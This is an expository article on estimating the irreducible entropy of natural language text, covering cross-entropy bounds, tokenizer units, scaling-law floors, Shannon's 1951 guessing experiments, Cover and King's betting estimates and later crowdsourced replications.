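# Estimates of the irreducible entropy of natural language text

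## What the entropy floor is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. Its developers score it by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to what the writer wrote next. Bigger models trained on more text generally have lower losses. There is a limit to how far the loss can fall, because writers make choices that the preceding text does not settle, such as a character's surname, the reading on a thermometer, or whether a sentence goes on after a comma. The entropy floor is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on a given body of text, with a given amount of preceding text.

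In 1948, Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* treated written language as a random source and defined a measure of its unpredictability. His 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated this measure at about one bit per letter for ordinary literary English. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, to the losses of many language models, and its constant term was 1.69 nats per token. The two numbers differ in their units, the text they are based on and the kind of evidence behind them, so comparing them requires some definitions.

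### Entropy and the entropy rate

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is before anyone knows the outcome. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and with base-2 logarithms the answer is in bits. Take a single letter. If the text so far makes it certain, its probability is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If two letters are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one letter has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, less than half that of the even choice. More generally, as Shannon noted, entropy is zero only when one option is certain, and for a fixed number of options it is highest when all of them are equally likely.

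A bit in this sense is also a unit of storage. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *n gram language models* borrows the example of a bettor who must tell a bookmaker which of eight horses to back in each race. A fixed code takes three binary digits per message. If the bettor picks the horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64, a shorter code is possible. The bettor can send 0 for the most frequent pick, 10 for the next, and so on up to six digits for the rare ones. The average message is then 2 bits, which equals the entropy. An option with probability p gets a message of −log₂ p digits, and the sum of these lengths over a whole text is its code length, the number of bits needed to store the text when a compressor uses a model's predictions.

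Letters in a text depend on one another, so the relevant measure is the entropy of the next letter given the letters before it. This conditional entropy is the average of the next letter's entropy after each possible preceding string, weighted by how often that string occurs. Using published frequency tables and a 26-letter alphabet without spaces, Shannon calculated 4.70 bits per letter if all letters are equally likely, 4.14 if only letter frequencies are known, 3.56 if the preceding letter is known, and about 3.3 if the two preceding letters are known. Extra context never raises the conditional entropy, which cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit as the context grows. That limit is the entropy rate, the average unpredictability of the next symbol given everything before it. The definition does not guarantee that the limit is above zero.

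### Cross-entropy, and why a loss bounds the floor from one side only

The calculation above needs the true probabilities, which nobody has for English beyond very short strings. What researchers do have is a model with probabilities q of its own. The model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q over the symbols that actually came next. Because those symbols turn up with their true frequencies p, the average tends towards −Σ p log q. Rewriting each −log q as −log p + log(p/q) splits it in two:

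cross-entropy = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = true entropy + KL divergence

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the added loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. It equals −Σ p ln(q/p). Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when q matches p.

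The skewed letter has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A model that gives the two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.64 bits, of which 0.17 is divergence. An overconfident model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 does slightly worse, at 0.68 bits, because its loss is so high when the rare letter occurs. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) split a language model's loss in the same way, averaged over contexts, into an irreducible part that depends only on the text and a reducible part, which is the model's loss minus the floor.

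Any model's expected loss is therefore an upper bound on the floor. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) used this fact in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. They built a model, collected a long sample of English, and divided the sample's code length under the model by its number of characters. Their model predicted each word from the two words before it and gave a bound of 1.75 bits per character. They called its central idea "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view, but a crude model still gives a valid, if loose, bound.

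This method works only if the sample is long enough for chance variation to average out and the model's builders have not used the sample. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gave the test text a probability of one would have zero loss and give no bound on the entropy. Even limiting the model to words that occur in the test text would lower the loss illegitimately. The second condition is harder to meet now that developers train on much of the public web. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the overlap with training data. For the same reason, *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) includes BBC articles with known dates among its texts.

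A measured loss does not give a lower bound on the entropy floor, because it is the sum of the floor and the model's divergence from the true distribution. A loss of 1.0 bit per character could mean a floor of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1, or a floor of 0.3 and a divergence of 0.7. A better model lowers the upper bound but still doesn't provide a lower bound.

A model's loss can equal the average entropy of its predictions even when the loss is well above the floor. The two are equal for any calibrated model (one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time), and a calibrated model can still predict poorly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always outputs the overall frequency of each token, which is perfectly calibrated but uses none of the information in the context. Scheibner and colleagues found a close match at long contexts in three of the four models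 they examined, but they caution that a near-perfect model is not the only possible explanation. Shannon's 1951 work includes a lower bound, but he derived it for an ideal predictor, and it holds for real guessers only to the extent that they come close to that ideal.

### Tokens, nats and bytes

Most language models predict text one token at a time, rather than one letter at a time. Tokens are chunks of text drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and a tokenizer cuts the text into them first. Scheibner and colleagues report that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and averages 4.79 characters per token on web text. Developers tend to use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (about 1.443 bits). Published losses are therefore usually in nats per token, and the amount of text in a token varies.

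The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the raw text. The formula in *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to train very small models, amounts to

bits per byte = (nats per token / 0.693) / bytes per token

and *Byte Language Models* (2026) has an equivalent one, with the bytes counted in UTF-8, the standard encoding of text. A loss of 2.0 nats per token, for instance, is 2.89 bits per token, and at 4.5 bytes per token that makes 0.64 bits per byte. Plain English letters take one byte each, so bits per byte and bits per character nearly coincide for English. They come apart in other scripts: most Chinese characters take three bytes.

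Loss per token depends heavily on the tokenizer, even between models that predict the text equally well. The contest's baseline model had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, averaging about 2.4 bytes each, and scored 1.2244 bits per byte, or roughly 2.04 nats per token. *Parameter Golf* also describes an 8,192-token vocabulary that averages about 3.7 bytes per token. A model that used this vocabulary and compressed the same text equally well would have a loss of 3.14 nats per token, about 50% higher.

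Bits per byte also has a weakness, which Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) demonstrate with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. With 1,024 tokens, it scores 10 bits per token, or about 4.2 bits per byte at the rate just given; with 8,192 tokens, it scores 13 bits per token but only about 3.5 bits per byte. Some tokenizers therefore give a model a better score before any training. This affects comparisons between imperfect models much more than the floor itself, since Schaeffer and Koyejo also show that only the true distribution gets the best score in bits per byte.

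Many papers report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits, or e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Perplexity per token has the same defect as loss per token.

### What the floor is relative to

The entropy floor depends first on the population of texts, so there is no single floor for English. Using the same model, Scheibner and colleagues measured clearly longer code lengths per character for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia articles, though they could not tell how much of the difference came from the poems themselves and how much from the model's training data.

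Entropy per symbol also depends on the choice of alphabet. Brown and colleagues predicted all 95 printable ASCII characters, including capitals and punctuation, whereas Shannon used 26 letters, or 27 symbols when he counted the space. In long passages the space is almost entirely predictable, so counting it increases the number of symbols but adds hardly any information. Taking an average word length of 4.5 letters, Shannon estimated that counting spaces multiplies the entropy per symbol by 4.5/5.5, or 0.818. A text with an entropy of 1 bit per letter therefore has about 0.82 bits per symbol when spaces are counted.

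The floor depends on how much context the predictor has. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text the code length per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context. The floor for a predictor that sees 2,000 tokens can be well above the entropy rate, which assumes unlimited context.

### The assumption of a stationary source

In practice, researchers average over one corpus and report the result as a property of the language. The justification is the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, which states that for a stationary and ergodic source, the average of −log p along a single long sequence converges to the entropy rate. A source is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on position in the sequence, and ergodic if, roughly, all sufficiently long sequences it produces have the same statistics.

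Natural language has neither property, so the assumption is an idealisation. *n gram language models* states that language is not stationary and calls the simplifying assumptions "incorrect but convenient". On ergodicity, Dębowski observes in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) that the frequency of keywords depends on a text's topic. The vocabulary of a book about whales does not approach the average for English, however long the book gets. Shannon described such cases in 1948 as mixed sources, in which one component is chosen at random at the start and the text follows that component's statistics throughout.

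The assumptions of stationarity and ergodicity matter when researchers let the context length go to infinity or treat one corpus's number as the entropy of English. If they instead draw passages at random from a defined population of documents and fix the context length, the average cross-entropy over those passages splits into entropy and divergence even if the text is not stationary, and so gives an upper bound on the entropy for that population.

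### Bounding the floor and extrapolating to it

Researchers have tried to measure the floor with two kinds of method. The first records how well an actual predictor does, such as a person guessing or betting on letters, a compression program or a language model. For example, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates the entropy rate by averaging a large language model's surprisal (−log q), and notes that this average is an upper bound on the true rate. Subject to the conditions above, all such figures are upper bounds, but they give little indication of how much lower the floor might be.

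The other family extrapolates to a predictor that nobody has. Researchers train models of increasing size, fit a curve to the losses, and read off the level at which the curve would flatten. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used the form

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is model size or training compute and L∞ is the constant that remains when x goes to infinity. They read this constant, the fitted floor (often written E), as an estimate of the data's true entropy, on the explicit assumption that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the distribution exactly. If it could not, the constant would also contain whatever divergence never goes away. One check is to fit the constant twice, against size and against compute. For images of 8 × 8 pixels the two fits gave 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token, but for mathematics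 problems they gave 0.28 and 0.14. For language, Henighan and colleagues wrote that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate at all.

A fitted floor can be too high or too low, and small errors in the measured losses produce larger errors in the floor. Suppose that three models, each ten times the size of the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The improvement halves at each step, so the curve levels off at a floor of 2.00. If the third loss were 2.28, the same formula would give a floor of 2.11, and if it were 2.22, the floor would be 1.86. A difference of 0.06 in one measurement therefore moves the floor by about 0.24.

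## Shannon's guessing experiments of 1951

A better predictor of text gives a tighter upper bound on its irreducible entropy, and in 1951 the best available predictor of English was a person. Shannon used human guessers because his earlier method, counting groups of letters, could not take long passages into account.

That method had given him about 2.3 bits per letter for statistical patterns spanning up to eight letters. The published tables covered groups of at most three letters, so he reached this figure partly by extrapolating from his results for shorter strings. He also checked it using word frequencies. The nth most common English word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n. Shannon ended the list at the 8,727th word, where he calculated that the probabilities add up to one, and got 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits per letter at 4.5 letters per word. He miscalculated both the cutoff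 and the entropy. The probabilities reach one only at about the 12,370th word, and the entropy of the list is then about 9.72 bits per word, or 2.16 bits per letter. Even the corrected calculation treats each word as independent of the words before it, so it leaves out grammar and meaning.

Larger tables would have helped only with somewhat longer strings. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 280 billion possible strings of eight symbols and about 10¹⁴³ strings of a hundred. In any collection of text, almost every 100-letter string occurs only once, so the letter after it would look certain and a naive count would put the entropy near zero. In *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, Schürmann and Grassberger counted strings in about 100 English texts totaling 70 million characters. They found 4.08 bits for a single symbol and 1.78 bits for a symbol whose five predecessors are known,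 and they warned that the method would be rather unreliable for strings of seven. Shannon's 2.3 bits, which excludes spaces, corresponds to about 1.9 bits with spaces included. Schürmann and Grassberger's estimate was already below that at six symbols, so Shannon's figure was probably somewhat too high.

### What the subject did

Shannon's new method relied on speakers implicitly knowing a great deal about the statistics of their language. The subject saw the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next symbol, which could be any of the 26 letters or a space. In the simplest version, the subject made one guess and then learned the right answer. On one passage of 129 symbols, 89 guesses (69%) were right. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

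In a second version, the subject guessed each symbol until correct, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. In a typical passage of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 of them, two guesses for 8, and more than five guesses for another 8. Shannon noted that subjects generally scored somewhat worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English.

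The main experiment measured how knowing the preceding letters affects prediction. Shannon took 100 random samples, each 15 letters long, from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed each sample letter by letter, which gave 100 predictions for each context length from 0 to 14 letters. A similar test gave another 100 predictions with 100 preceding letters known. The subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words, and frequency tables for single letters, pairs and triples. For contexts of zero and one letter, Shannon used scores calculated from the frequency tables instead of the subject's guesses, because the tables were based on much larger samples.

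With no context, the best first guess is always a space, which is correct 18% of the time. The share of correct first guesses rose to 60% with 14 letters of context and 80% with 100. Shannon's paper refers to "the subject" and thanks Mary Shannon and B. M. Oliver for their help. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), Shannon's wife was the only subject.

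### The reduced text and the identical twin

The experimenter recorded one number for each symbol of the passage, and Shannon called the resulting list the reduced text. One of his passages begins "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", and its reduced text begins 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 2. The subject guessed T, H and E each on the first try but needed five guesses for the R.

The reduced text keeps all the information in the passage. To show this, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin, "mathematically, not just biologically identical", who makes the same guesses in the same situation. The twin receives only the numbers. The first number is 1, so the twin's first guess, T, is correct. The twin then guesses H, and the second number is also 1, so H is correct too. At the fourth symbol, the twin knows THE and the number is 5, so the letter is the twin's fifth guess, R. The twin has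 the same context at every step as the subject had, and can therefore recover the whole passage.

The guessing has thus translated the passage into a new alphabet, the numbers 1 to 27, without losing any information. The numbers occur with very unequal frequencies, because much of the structure that lay in complicated relations between letters now appears as a large number of 1s. Counting how often each number occurs can therefore give some information about the entropy of the text.

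### The two bounds

Let q₁ be the share of symbols that the subject found on the first guess, q₂ the share found on the second, and so on up to q₂₇. If H is the entropy of the next symbol given a context of fixed length, Shannon's bounds are

upper bound: H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

lower bound: H ≥ Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

where q₂₈ counts as zero. An invented case shows why there are two. Suppose that the subject always needs one or two guesses, and that 80% of the symbols take one. Perhaps every symbol is a choice between two letters with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, in which case the entropy is 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60% of the symbols are certain and the other 40% are even choices between two letters. The subject again gets 80% right on the first guess, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits. The upper formula gives 0.72 and the lower formula gives 0.4.

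The upper bound follows from the twin argument. Once the context is known, each guess number corresponds to exactly one letter, so the uncertainty about the number equals the uncertainty about the letter. An estimate based only on how often each number occurs ignores context, so it can overstate this uncertainty but not understate it. The bound is valid even if the guesser is poor, though it is then higher than necessary.

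The lower bound is harder to derive and assumes an ideal guesser, who always tries the letters in descending order of their true probability. In that order, the probabilities after any context form a descending staircase, which Shannon cut into horizontal slabs. The slab covering the first i letters has a height equal to the drop in probability from letter i to letter i + 1. Its i letters are equally likely, so its entropy is log₂ i. The entropy of a mixture of distributions is never less than the weighted average of their entropies, so the entropy after that context is at least the weighted average of the slabs' entropies. Averaging over all contexts turns the drops into the differences qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁ and gives the formula. The bound is exact only when the possible letters after each context are all equally likely.

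Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, credit Shannon with a simpler lower bound, Σ qᵢ log₂ i. It never exceeds his actual formula, so it is also valid for an ideal guesser, but it is looser. On Shannon's 100-letter data it gives about 0.41 bits, compared with 0.65 from his actual formula. Lower bounds from different studies are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same formula.

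### From the guess counts to 0.6 and 1.3 bits

With 100 letters known, the subject found 80 symbols on the first guess and 7 on the second. The other 13 took between 4 and 14 guesses. The lower bound can be regrouped to show how much each count matters, with guess number i contributing qᵢ [i log₂ i − (i − 1) log₂ (i − 1)].

| Guess number | Symbols out of 100 | Contribution to upper bound (bits) | Contribution to lower bound (bits) |
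|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.269 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.152 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| 7, 9, 12 and 14 | 1 each | 0.266 | 0.188 |
| Total, before rounding | 100 | 1.242 | 0.648 |

Both bounds depend heavily on a few rare events. The four symbols that took seven or more guesses account for more than a fifth of the upper bound and more than a quarter of the lower bound.

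The published bounds are 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The lower bound matches the raw calculation after rounding, but the upper one doesn't, because Shannon smoothed the counts first. An ideal guesser is never right more often on a later guess than on an earlier one, but here no symbols were guessed correctly on the third guess, 3 on the fourth and 4 on the fifth. Shannon attributed such irregularities to chance and averaged the small counts in groups. For the data with three letters known, for example, he kept the first three counts and spread the remaining 21 symbols evenly over guesses 4 to 20.

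Shannon did not publish how he grouped the counts for the 100-letter data. Keeping the first two counts and averaging over guesses 3 to 7 and 8 to 14 gives lower and upper bounds of 0.64 and 1.33 bits, which round to his figures. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, instead averaged each count with the counts for guess numbers between half and twice its own, and got 0.68 and 1.43 bits. The lower bound changes little, but the upper bound varies by almost 0.2 bits for the same 100 observations.

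The figures of 0.6 and 1.3 are in bits per symbol, with the space counted as a symbol. Dividing them by Shannon's conversion factor of 0.818 gives about 0.7 and 1.6 bits per letter for text without spaces. His "order of one bit per letter" is a round number within this range.

### How much weight the bounds can bear

The lower bound assumes that the subject predicts ideally, which no human does. For example, a text might be completely predictable from a rule the subject has not noticed, so its true entropy is zero. If the subject finds half the letters on the first guess and half on the second, the lower formula still gives 1 bit. As with a model's loss, we cannot tell from the guess counts whether the text is unpredictable or the predictor is missing something.

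Shannon was aware of the problem. He answered that the formula gives too low a value even for an ideal guesser, because real contexts rarely leave a set of equally likely letters. His unpublished "rough calculations" indicated that this error more than offset the subject's mistakes. That may well be right for patterns that people can use, but it does not rule out a lower entropy due to patterns that people miss altogether. The 0.6 figure is therefore plausible but not guaranteed.

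In a side experiment, Shannon had the subject guess the letter before a known passage as well as the letter after it, since entropy is the same in both directions. Out of 101 letters, the subject got 70 right on the first guess going forwards and 66 going backwards, a difference small enough to be chance. This gives only a hint of how far the subject falls short of an ideal predictor, because it compares the same person on a familiar and a less familiar task, and both scores could be well below the ideal.

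The upper bound holds even if the guesser isn't ideal, but estimating it reliably takes an adequate sample. If the 100 predictions were independent, the estimate's standard error was about 0.19 bits. Small samples also tend to make entropy look too low, because they miss rare outcomes. Schürmann and Grassberger give the leading correction as (M − 1)/2N nats, where M is the number of possible outcomes and N the number of observations. If only the nine guess numbers that occurred were possible, this adds 0.06 bits and raises the bound from 1.24 to 1.30. If all 27 were possible, it adds 0.19 bits and raises the bound to 1.43. These happen to be close to the values that Shannon and Mahoney reached by smoothing. The correction is approximate with so few observations, but it suggests that the unsmoothed 1.24 is too low.

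Shannon's results at shorter contexts show the same noise. He proved that neither bound can rise as the context grows, but his upper bound goes from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 with six, and then to 1.8 with seven. Ren and colleagues concluded from a much larger experiment that a stable estimate might need as many as 1,000 predictions at each context length, and that using fewer could underestimate the entropy.

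The upper bound also depends on who does the guessing. Ren and colleagues cite a later experiment by Jamison and Jamison in which two people guessing with 100 letters of context gave upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits. Shannon's bound of 1.3 bits came from one subject and one book. The higher bounds do not contradict it, since the texts differed and a weaker guesser always gives a looser bound.

Shannon expected that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower the entropy further, and later measurements show it still falling as the context grows well beyond 100 letters. His data are not enough to determine the limit. Dębowski recounts in *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (2018) that Hilberg replotted the same points on logarithmic axes in 1990 and concluded that the entropy rate of English was zero.

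### Narrowing the gap between the bounds

The two bounds would differ even with a perfect guesser and an unlimited sample, because a guess number shows the order of the subject's preferences but not their strength. A subject who is 99% sure of E and one who slightly prefers E to A both guess E first. Later experimenters measured the strength of these preferences by having people bet on the next letter. Others kept the guessing method and tried to extract more information from it.

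Levitin and Reingold (1994), in *Entropy of Natural Languages*, refined the guessing procedure and used linear programming, which minimizes a quantity subject to linear constraints, to find the best lower bound. They applied the method to 1,000 independent samples of Hebrew, ten times as many as Shannon had at any one context length, and reduced the gap between the bounds by a factor of 2.25. The same factor would shrink Shannon's raw gap of 0.59 bits to 0.26, but the Hebrew result may not carry over to English. Better mathematics also cannot reveal regularities in the text that the guessers failed to use.

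Mahoney asked where the true value tends to lie between the bounds. He replaced the human subject with a compression program, a small neural network that predicts each character from the previous five. Unlike a person, the program gives an explicit probability for every character, so Mahoney could measure its loss directly. He then ranked the characters by probability, counted the correct one's rank as the number of guesses, and calculated Shannon's bounds from the ranks alone. He ran the program on Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*, reduced to 27 symbols.

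| Characters of the novel used | Lower bound (bits) | Measured loss (bits) | Upper bound (bits) | Position between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.013 | 3.028 | 3.131 | 0.907 |
| 100,000 | 1.600 | 2.375 | 2.670 | 0.724 |
| 731,361 | 1.416 | 2.061 | 2.448 | 0.625 |

In the last column, 0 means the loss equals the lower bound and 1 means it equals the upper bound. As the program processed more text and predicted better, its loss moved towards the lower bound. Mahoney suggested that this happened because the upper bound is exact when all positions in a text are equally hard to predict, but the ends of words are much easier for a good predictor than the beginnings.

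He then assumed that the position would be below 0.6 for natural language, and concluded that the entropy of English was less than 1.0 bit per character by Shannon's bounds, or less than 1.1 by his own smoothed ones. A position of exactly 0.6 gives 1.02 and 1.13 bits, so he rounded both limits down slightly. He was also extrapolating from a program whose loss never fell below 1.9 bits. In a second test, on *Alice in Wonderland*, the position fell from 0.862 with one character of context to 0.657 with four, but rose to 0.660 with five.

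In these tests, Mahoney uses "true entropy" to mean entropy relative to the model, which in practice is the program's loss on the novel. The human equivalent is the loss Shannon's subject would have had if she could have stated her probabilities. Mahoney's figure of 1.0 to 1.1 bits is therefore best read as an estimate of how well one person predicted one book from 100 letters of context, and the book's irreducible entropy could be lower.

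## Cover and King's betting experiment and its successors

In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next symbol to measure the strength of their preferences, which guess counts leave out. Shannon's method gives only bounds on the entropy, but a bettor's winnings can be used to estimate the entropy itself, provided the bettor knows the true probabilities.

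### The bets and the estimate

The subject starts with a capital of 1 and sees the beginning of a passage. Before each new symbol, the subject divides the whole capital among the 26 letters and the space. The odds are 27 for 1, so the experimenter keeps all the stakes and pays 27 times the amount bet on the symbol that comes next. This payout becomes the subject's capital for the next bet.

If b is the share of the capital on the correct symbol, the bet multiplies the capital by 27b. A subject with no idea what comes next can stake 1/27 on everything and will never gain or lose. After n symbols the capital is

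Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

and Cover and King's estimate of the entropy is

Ĥ = (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) × log₂ 27 bits per symbol

where log₂ 27, or 4.755 bits, is the entropy of 27 equally likely symbols. Taking the logarithm of Sₙ gives n plus the sum of the log₂₇ bᵢ. The bracket therefore equals minus the average of log₂₇ bᵢ, and the factor log₂ 27 converts this to bits. The estimate is the average of −log₂ bᵢ, which is the cross-entropy loss with stakes in place of a model's probabilities.

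Suppose a subject has read "the dog chased the ca" and the text continues with "t up".

| Next symbol | Share staked on it | Capital multiplied by | Capital afterwards | −log₂ of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.90 | 24.30 | 24.3 | 0.15 |
| space | 0.80 | 21.60 | 524.9 | 0.32 |
| U | 0.05 | 1.35 | 708.6 | 4.32 |
| P | 0.50 | 13.50 | 9,565.9 | 1.00 |

The base-27 logarithm of 9,565.9 is 2.781, so the estimate is (1 − 2.781/4) × 4.755, or 1.45 bits per symbol. Averaging the last column gives the same answer. The U accounts for three quarters of the total. If the subject had bet nothing on it, the capital would have fallen to zero and the estimate would have been infinite, so a careful bettor bets something on every symbol.

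### Why the estimate is an upper bound

Let p be the true probabilities of the next symbol and b the subject's stakes. The average growth of the capital per bet, in bits, is

Σ p log₂(27b) = log₂ 27 − H − D

where H is the entropy and D is the KL divergence of the stakes from the true probabilities. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, a set of lecture slides, derives a general version for horse races, in which a bettor's growth rate is the bookmaker's divergence from the truth minus the bettor's own. Here the bookmaker's odds treat all 27 symbols as equally likely.

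Cover and King's formula subtracts the growth from log₂ 27, which leaves H + D. For a bettor who bets in proportion to the true probabilities, D = 0. If the text is also stationary and ergodic, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that this bettor's estimate from a single passage converges to the entropy as the passage gets longer. Any other bettor has a positive D, so their estimate ends up above the entropy in the long run. Over a short passage, even a poor bettor's estimate can fall below the entropy by luck.

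The argument requires the subjects to aim for long-run growth rather than the highest expected capital. If one symbol has a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, staking everything on the more likely symbol multiplies the capital by 21.6 on average, against 18.4 for stakes of 0.8 and 0.2. But a bettor who stakes everything each time has only an 11% chance of having any capital left after ten such bets.

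### Twelve bettors and one sentence

Cover and King ran two experiments. In the first, 12 people from Stanford bet on the same 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian*, the biography that Shannon had used. Their estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character and averaged 1.59. In the second, as Ren and colleagues recount, two people bet on 220 characters of a popular psychology book, giving estimates of 1.26 and 1.30. Cover and King concluded that the entropy of English was about 1.3 bits per symbol.

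Cover and King also pooled the 12 bettors. One way to do this is to average their final capitals and apply the formula to the average, which gives the 1.34 bits per character that Tune quotes for the book. This estimate depends almost entirely on the best bettor. The best and worst bettors differed by 0.61 bits per character, so after 75 characters the best had tens of trillions of times as much capital as the worst. The average capital was therefore roughly the best bettor's capital divided by 12. Dividing by 12 adds log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, over the whole passage, which is 0.05 bits per character and raises the estimate from 1.29 to 1.34. The pooled estimate is higher because it doesn't assume knowledge of who will bet best, whereas quoting 1.29 as the human result means choosing the best bettor after seeing the results.

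Cover and King got their lowest figure, 1.25, by taking a weighted average of the subjects' betting schemes, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). This average can do better than the best individual bettor because people make their mistakes in different places. Suppose that one bettor stakes 0.8 on the first correct symbol and 0.2 on the second, and another does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.32 bits per symbol. Averaging their stakes puts 0.5 on the correct symbol both times, which gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol. The loss of an average stake is never more than the average of the losses. The combined score is a proper upper bound on the entropy only if the weights do not depend on symbols that have not yet been revealed. Weights tuned to the whole passage would make the score too low.

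The agreement with Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 is weaker confirmation than it appears. A bettor can always match the guessing bound by staking fixed fractions on her ranked guesses, such as 80% on the first and 7% on the second, without judging how certain she is each time. If she predicts as well as Shannon's subject and also judges her certainty well, she should score below 1.3. Most of Cover and King's subjects scored higher, so on this passage they either ranked the symbols less well than Shannon's subject or staked badly.

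The choice of passage also raises doubt. All 12 people bet on the same 75 characters, so adding bettors did not make the text more representative. The sentence was difficult at least for Teahan and Cleary's compression program, which got 1.73 bits per character on it, compared with 1.49 for the 46,137 characters of the book's last chapter. In *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, Kontoyiannis (1996) applied an estimator based on repeated strings to 75-character pieces of five sentences by Jane Austen and got results from 1.25 to 1.84. That range is about as wide as the gap between Cover and King's best and worst bettors.

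### The Mechanical Turk study

Ren and colleagues tried to solve the problem of scale by recruiting people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first used Cover and King's method, but most of the workers gave up before finishing because they had to set odds for 27 symbols every time. Ren and colleagues then went back to Shannon's guessing game, so their results are bounds calculated from guess counts.

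In total, 683 workers made 172,954 predictions, compared with 1,600 by Shannon's subject. The text was 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging 151 characters. Each worker started at the beginning of a sentence and guessed each character until correct. The screen showed the text so far, the wrong letters already tried and the number of guesses left. Workers could not make more guesses than the sentence had characters, so few reached the end. Each position up to the 70th character has about 1,950 predictions, and the number falls quickly after that.

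Ren and colleagues had limited control over the quality of the data. They accepted only workers in the United States, Canada, Great Britain and Australia, but could not check anyone's native language or stop people from searching for the sentence online. They decided against a design that moved on after a wrong guess, because workers could then have typed at random. To check their results, they looked at the share of correct first guesses, which rose to nearly 80% at 100 characters, about the same as for Shannon's subject.

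The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.407 bits per character, at the 70th character. To estimate the value for unlimited context, they fitted the curve

F(n) = A n^(β−1) + h

to the upper bounds at positions n = 1 to 70, where h is the level at which the curve flattens. The fit gave h = 1.393 and β = 0.484. The distance from the final level then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as much context. A second formula fitted equally well and gave 1.353. A third gave 1.573, which they rejected because it was higher than what they had already measured. They also note that the measured points at large n fell below the fitted curve, and that their data do not rule out an entropy rate of zero.

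To estimate the sampling error, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random subsets of 1,000 sessions each (a session is one worker's attempt at one sentence). The average was 1.412, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1.383 and 1.438. The subsets shared many sessions and all came from the same 225 sentences, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Ren and colleagues' headline estimate is lower, at 1.22 bits. They reasoned that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so they ranked the sessions by average number of guesses per character and fitted the curve to the best 1,000. They could not give an interval for this estimate because there is only one set of the best 1,000 sessions. Selecting the best sessions lowered the estimate by 0.19 bits, several times the margin of sampling error around 1.412.

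Discarding careless workers is reasonable, but a session can also rank highly because the sentence was easy, or because the worker was lucky or looked up the answer. An average over sessions selected for their low scores is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so the 1.41 from all sessions is the safer figure.

Lavreniuk and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. In January 2026, they ran the guessing game with 184 Ukrainian volunteers, who saw the first 70 characters of a sentence from a recent news article and guessed what followed. After removing 30 suspiciously good sessions, they calculated the upper bound while leaving out different shares of the worst sessions.

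| Worst sessions left out | Upper bound (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.830 |
| 50% | 1.382 |
| 65% | 1.201 |
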